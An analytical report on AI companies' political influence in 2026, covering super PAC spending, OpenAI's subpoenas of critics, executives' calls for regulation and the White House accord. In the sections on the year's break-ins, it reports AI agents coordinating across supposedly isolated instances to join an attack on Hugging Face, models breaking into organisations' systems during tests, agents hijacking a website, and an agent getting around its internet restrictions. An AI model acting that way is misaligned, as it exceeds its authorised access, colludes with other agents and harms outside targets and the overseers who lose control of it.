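Democrats won control of Congress, and the groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports. The two networks' own results look better for the industry. NDTV Profit gives these figures from shortly after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
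|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The share of backed candidates who won is weak evidence of the super PACs' influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were already expected to win. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Wiener and Rutinel, who had both worked on state AI laws before running for Congress.

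The industry lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race through two campaign arms, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists only $2.51 million for Building the Future itself. Its candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", but Democrats did well across the country, so it's hard to say how much AI contributed to her defeat.

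Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Investors with such varied holdings also have views on taxes and cryptocurrency, so their party donations can't be read as a position on frontier AI.

Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped did not adopt its position. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails. A super PAC can support candidates without their agreement, so these candidates had made no promises to it. The money may matter more later, when a donor wants a meeting or a legislator is deciding whether to antagonise one.

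Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. To stop or weaken federal rules, the network may therefore need only enough allies to block a bill, rather than a majority that shares its views. That gives it an advantage over Public First, though Leading the Future would need the same 60 votes to pass the federal override it wants.

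### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. The subpoenas were part of its court dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home in August while he was having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices. He also said Musk did not fund the group.

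Kwon defended the subpoenas. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, which he said raised legitimate questions about who was behind it. He said any organisation that enters a lawsuit should expect a subpoena.

OpenAI had a reasonable ground for asking Encode about its funding, because Encode had chosen to take part in the case and one of its supporters, the Future of Life Institute, had received money from Musk years earlier. That doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. The Midas Project, which also received a demand, had not filed a brief for Musk. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand may hesitate to criticise the company again. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not seem great and that saying so might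 put his career at risk.

### Two studies of how companies influence policy

Campaign donations and lawsuits leave public records, but most influence on policy doesn't. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts which channels AI companies used to influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering the discussion towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in nine.

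These figures show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The experts may also have thought first of what they see in their own work, such as company grants for an academic or lobbyists for a congressional aide.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one formal channel, public comments to federal agencies, much more closely. When a US agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. Tran and colleagues selected 40 AI dockets, across ten federal agencies, that had led to some government response. They excluded comments under two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns and material without usable text, which reduced the total from 13,698 comments to 2,664.

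They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Checked against documents the researchers had marked by hand, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct. They then compared groups of commenters, allowing for the length of a comment, the organisation and the docket. Their estimates imply the following numbers of citations in a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Compared with business |
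|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Many associations represent companies, so some firms may leave the legal argument to them. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate what the industry submits.

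Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and these included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. But the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

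These results count against the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence through public comments. They don't show that companies have little influence, because lobbying and private meetings don't appear in a docket. Tran and colleagues think the results conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They have a point, but a citation count is a crude measure of evidence. A developer's description of an unpublished test of its own model may give an agency more information than a comment with ten references, even though it would not count as a citation.

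Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each citation was meant to support, or what was on the cited websites, the most common kind of source. They also note that they couldn't measure whether the evidence changed a rule, since many of the dockets have not led to one. The business group mixes companies of every kind, as in the surveys of researchers, so the study can't show how frontier developers behave, or whether companies that oppose regulation cite less than those that support it.

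### Should companies help to write the rules?

*AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026), published by Semafor in April 2026, collected three views on companies' role in shaping AI regulation. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, wanted companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He argued that American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should expect them to act in the public interest.

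Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the larger problem was government's lack of knowledge. Officials often don't know which questions to ask, he said, while companies know how well safety tests work and what new training methods can do. Rules written without that knowledge could fail or do harm. He wanted government to build its own expertise, but expected this to take too long, given how fast AI is advancing.

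Nathan Leamer went further and called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think government could regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. He runs Build American AI, the advocacy group in the Leading the Future network, so one would expect him to support a large industry role. His argument still needs an answer, because Chilukuri makes much the same point.

The three agree more than they appear to. Hauser wants government to collect as much information from companies as it can, and Leamer accepts a role for academics, officials and voters. They disagree mainly about who should turn that information into law. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to separate giving information from shaping the law, since it combined a useful warning about fines with a request for narrower whistleblower protection.

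Legislators could ask companies for technical facts in writing and publish the answers, with exceptions for security and real trade secrets. University researchers and rival developers could then challenge a company's claim that a test is unworkable. Legislators would rely less on private meetings, where a legislator with two aides often has nobody to ask for a second opinion. This depends on the government having people who can judge the replies, and Chilukuri complains that it has too few.

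## Executives who ask for regulation, in 2023 and in 2026

Some chief executives of AI companies have asked for binding rules themselves, most prominently in May 2023 and September 2026. These requests seem to go against the executives' interests, since their own companies would have to comply. Both times, critics replied that the companies expected to gain from the rules because competitors would find them harder to follow.

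### Licences and extinction in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. He said the rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He also said he owned no shares in OpenAI, so a higher share price was not an obvious motive, though his standing still depended on the company's success. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

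Eight days later, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave. The remark matters because the AI Act was much closer to becoming law than the licensing agency he had proposed.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other academics. The statement doesn't mention regulation, so signing it didn't commit anyone to supporting a bill. A year later, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

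### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists used that fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. At about the same time, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a handful of companies would end up controlling AI.

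Both critics had interests of their own. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which published the weights of its main models.

Hassabis rejected LeCun's accusation in a CNBC interview. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by large companies. His reply is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but not to the claim that they used it, since a company can exploit a danger that independent scientists believe in.

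David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also noted that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

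In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues more generally that AI safety regulation is at relatively high risk of capture, and that capture would worsen harms and injustices that AI already produces. The risk is plausible because a few companies have far more at stake than any ordinary citizen and hold most of the technical knowledge. But the same conditions also help companies that want weak rules, so we can't infer from them which kind of capture to expect.

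### The break-ins and the requests of 2026

The companies asked for rules again after several of their own failures. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the spring, rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Company officials had known about this for weeks and had not disclosed it.

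On September 9, the day Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. OpenAI asked for common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements, compulsory incident reports and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

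Amodei had gone further three months earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Outside organisations would test every model above a training-compute threshold for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

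Three days after OpenAI's request, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could act together against outside targets. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three parts:

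- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

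Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. That is a legitimate reason to have changed his mind, but Anthropic's position had changed too. It was well behind OpenAI in 2023, so a pause would have hurt it more then than in 2026, when it was one of the two leaders.

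### What self-interest would predict

The critics' argument starts from compliance costs, which are largely fixed. If safety tests and audits cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual revenue. The same cost would take about 0.025% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

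Second, these costs keep newcomers out of the market, so the leading companies keep more customers and can charge higher prices. Third, warning that a product needs a special law is good publicity, because it makes the product sound powerful and the company look responsible. Finally, a company that proposes rules early can influence how the law defines a dangerous model, who tests it and whether states may go further.

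If this explains the requests, they should look different from requests by executives who mainly fear the technology.

| | If the request mainly serves the company | If it mainly reflects concern about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Smaller competitors as well as the leaders | Anyone with a sufficiently dangerous model |
| What the rules require | Mostly what the company already does | Some things it would not otherwise do |
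| Specific bills | Support for regulation in general, opposition to bills that could pass | Support for some imperfect bills |
| The company's own conduct | No costly step unless competitors take it too | Some costly steps taken alone |
| Control over the terms | Companies choose the evaluators and standards | Somebody independent chooses them |
| Timing | Follows competition and fundraising | Follows evidence of danger |

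A company can ask for regulation out of both concern for safety and commercial self-interest, and critics often accept this. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). He still warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

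### Who would have to comply

The prediction about smaller competitors fits start-ups poorly. Six days after Altman's testimony in 2023, he and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not face licences or audits. In 2026 OpenAI asked for rules that would cover only the few laboratories with the resources to build frontier models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). Anthropic's proposal also applies only above a high threshold. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would therefore probably be exempt and pay none of the $20 million in the example.

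Critics close to the White House still argued that the rules would raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. That could be true of medium-sized developers that have just crossed a threshold, and it could become true of start-ups if Congress later lowered the threshold.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for the companies to ask for pacing just as these cheaper models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries.

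OpenAI said that national rules should not restrict open models, but it also wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do rather than on company size. A law can't fully satisfy both requests. If it covered every model as capable as the best one on the day it passed, it would apply to open-weight models about four months later, assuming they stay as far behind the best models as they are now. Their developers would then have to show that a model is safe even though anyone can remove its safeguards. Exempting open-weight models would leave equally dangerous models unregulated.

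Anthropic's compute threshold might affect these competitors less, since a developer that trains a good model with little compute could stay below it. The threshold would therefore be less useful for suppressing cheap rivals than Amodei's trade proposals. Like Anthropic's July requests, those proposals include tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protection against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

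*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as saying the plan would hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". China's government has an obvious interest in that reading, but a slowdown does hurt the leading companies commercially unless something also slows the companies behind them. A company four months ahead of a competitor would lose its lead if a law delayed only its own next model by six months, but would keep it if the competitor were delayed as much. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

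He also has a safety reason to want the chip controls, since a slowdown in democratic countries might do little good if Chinese developers kept going. Both motives lead to the same proposal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### How tightly the rules would bind the companies

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a wider limit on the pace of progress.

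The first two largely match what the leading developers already do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter action than Amodei does, notes that the major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers. He also worries, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies could comply without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from the safety policy it follows.

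The speed limits differ because they would bind the companies closest to automating AI research, and Amodei says Anthropic is one of them. The power to block a release would also hurt a company whose growth depends on new models, although Anthropic's draft bill would allow a block only through a federal judge and only for very serious, near-term risks.

Amodei also gave up some protections that a company seeking control over the terms would want to keep. In passages quoted by Zvi, he wrote that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Large companies usually want a single national rule that limits both state laws and lawsuits. His proposal is only an outline, and it will be easier to judge when Congress votes on the exact wording.

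OpenAI's record fits the self-interest account better. Its September statement did not endorse a particular federal bill. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's June framework and found that it described the override of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Policymakers would have to work out most of what the system needs to function.

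The company did change its position on specific bills. On September 9 it backed four in California, including some it had not endorsed before, and said recent progress in AI had made it reconsider. The table shows what the four bills would do, according to Diario TI.

| Bill | Main duty | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for organisations that assess AI risks | The state and the assessors; developers need not hire them |
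| AB 1405 | Registers AI auditors and requires them to be independent | Auditors, with compulsory registration for covered audits from 2029 |
| SB 1119 | Risk assessments and child-safety audits for companion chatbots | Companies that run such chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Screening of orders for potentially dangerous genetic sequences | Makers and suppliers of synthetic DNA |

Only SB 1119 would put much of a burden on a company like OpenAI, and it concerns chatbots rather than frontier models as such. The legislature had already passed SB 813 and AB 1405 when OpenAI announced its support, and Governor Newsom signed them the same day. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept costly rules.

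Lehane's agenda for the 2028 presidential election, published in early November, goes further. It calls for enforceable safety standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). SB 1047 contained both in 2024, and OpenAI opposed it. The company can reply that its main argument at the time was that Congress should act rather than California.

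Lehane also warned against a moratorium on data centres, which would restrict OpenAI directly by limiting its supply of computing power. He compared backing one to voting for the Iraq war in 2002, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). His opposition fits the company's interest, but someone who supports safety testing can consistently oppose a moratorium, since it would hold back harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

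### Choosing the evaluators

Evaluators with permanent access could learn much more than the public learns from company reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An executive interested only in appearances would have little reason to point this out.

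Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who graded them, not asking for more oversight by that agency. This is a fair description of the voluntary commitments, but less fair to Amodei's June proposal, under which either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would do the testing. Stosz now works for an organisation that evaluates AI models, so he also has a stake in who gets this work.

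By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing something useful but had not given the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. Admitting outsiders therefore seems to have real drawbacks for the companies, and neither was willing to accept all of them.

### What the companies gave up

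OpenAI took the most visible steps that could cost it money. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

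The cost of these steps is hard to estimate from outside, but Anthropic's accounts indicate the scale. The company spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, or roughly $54 million a day. A pause that left a tenth of that capacity unused for two weeks would waste about $76 million. Lost growth could cost far more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and delaying all growth at that rate by two weeks would cost the company about $5 billion over the following year. A training pause would probably cost much less than that, because the company could still sell its existing models.

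Shelving a finished model is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, because it gives competitors time to win customers. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost contracts and stricter laws. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, about a week before it asked Congress to require pre-release evaluations.

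A pause supports the claim that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it isn't a call for regulation, because a company can take a danger seriously and still prefer to manage it without a government agency. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

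### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a share offering when Amodei published his September essay, so some readers saw the essay as marketing. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, told the Associated Press that AI companies' warnings seemed meant to win over investors. He thought the warnings would create "a wall or a moat" by making the leading developers look like the safest partners for chipmakers and cloud companies.

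The shares went on sale two months later. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced them at $83, above its planned range. The offering and a private sale to investors including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reported that it was the largest public offering in history.

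The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $280 million per founder on average. HeadTopics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) put the value of each founder's remaining shares at more than $17 billion. A rule that reduced the share price by 5% would cost each of them about $850 million. Since they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, they would bear about $170 million of that loss themselves and their charities would bear the rest. Stakes this large give the founders a reason to avoid rules that would hurt the company as well as to seek rules that would help it.

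Safety was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. Its website for the offering described the company as dedicated to securing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks, and its investor presentation had a chapter on frontier and safety research. The risk warnings in the prospectus are weaker evidence of this, because American law requires a company to disclose serious risks to people who buy its shares.

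It is also unclear whether talk of slowing down helped the share price. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, but technology shares had been falling since early October. Anthropic has also committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing. A legal speed limit on AI development could reduce its growth and leave it paying for capacity it could no longer use profitably, so an ordinary adviser on share offerings would not suggest asking Congress for one.

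Anthropic was correct to reply that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, and Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 and its support for SB 53 also came long before the offering. The offering therefore can't explain why Anthropic started asking for regulation, though it could have influenced when and how forcefully it asked for more.

OpenAI's change is easier to attribute to outside pressure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation, thinks public fear made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, so their next best move was to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Her explanation fits the order of events, because OpenAI resisted several bills until its agents had caused a public scandal. But the timing would be the same if the scandal had shocked executives into changing course.

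The timing of the requests doesn't show what prompted them, because the break-ins, faster progress, the midterm campaign and preparations for the share offerings all fell within a few months. A better test is whether the executives keep asking for regulation after their companies have raised the money. By early December, only about two weeks had passed since Anthropic's offering closed. OpenAI wasn't expected to offer shares until 2027 at the earliest, so it still had a reason to look responsible.

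### The White House accord

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. The companies agreed to four layers of control, as described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
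- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duty. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text says it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

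Supporters and opponents of binding rules both signed the accord, so a signature is almost no evidence of what a company wants from Congress. OpenAI had written less than three weeks earlier that voluntary commitments were not enough. Signing was consistent with that view if OpenAI saw the accord as a first step, and Amodei later wrote that the accord called for measures similar to his own, but a company hoping to avoid a law would have signed too.

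*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques can also work against regulation, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The accord fits this description well. Its standards come from the companies, and a legislator reluctant to vote for a law can now say that the companies already have auditors.

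Their argument is about the effects of the practices, so it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. An evaluation can find a dangerous fault in a model and still weaken the case for a law. It can also strengthen that case, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures of break-ins during tests did in 2026. How the practice affects regulation depends on whether outsiders see the results and can act on them.

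### Executives who oppose binding rules

The executives on the other side have at least as much money at stake. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta was trailing OpenAI and Anthropic, so a limit on everyone's progress could have kept it behind. The accord, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step", sets no such limit.

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed releasing one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If OpenAI gets credit for holding back a model, Meta should get credit for this delay. It supports his claim that companies can restrain themselves, though it doesn't show that all of them will.

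Musk's company, xAI, was also behind the leaders, but he backed Amodei's call. A slowdown could have helped xAI if it applied mainly to the leaders, or hurt it if it applied to everyone. Two executives in similar positions could therefore have selfish reasons for opposite stances, so self-interest is a poor guide unless we know what rule each expected.

Jensen Huang's interest was simpler while he ran Nvidia. Most developers train their models on its chips, so slower training would probably mean fewer sales. In a phone call he took from Trump on stage, he agreed there had been too much alarmism and said companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic, a developer that wanted stricter rules, in the private sale. Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and his later statements could show whether the job had influenced his view.

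Venture investors were pleased that the White House wanted the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* (2026), a report from San Francisco's Tech Week in October. They usually argue that regulation hurts start-ups. Most start-ups are exempt from the frontier laws passed so far, which weakens both this argument and the claim that Anthropic wrote those laws to destroy start-ups. The investors' argument is stronger for the many state AI bills that regulate uses such as hiring and also apply to smaller companies.

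The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest, but many of those companies could gain from light rules or cheap open models. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because it sells AI has a similar reason to discount Sacks's accusation against the company. Readers can still check his claim that Anthropic's proposals would hurt start-ups, and the thresholds are strong evidence against it.
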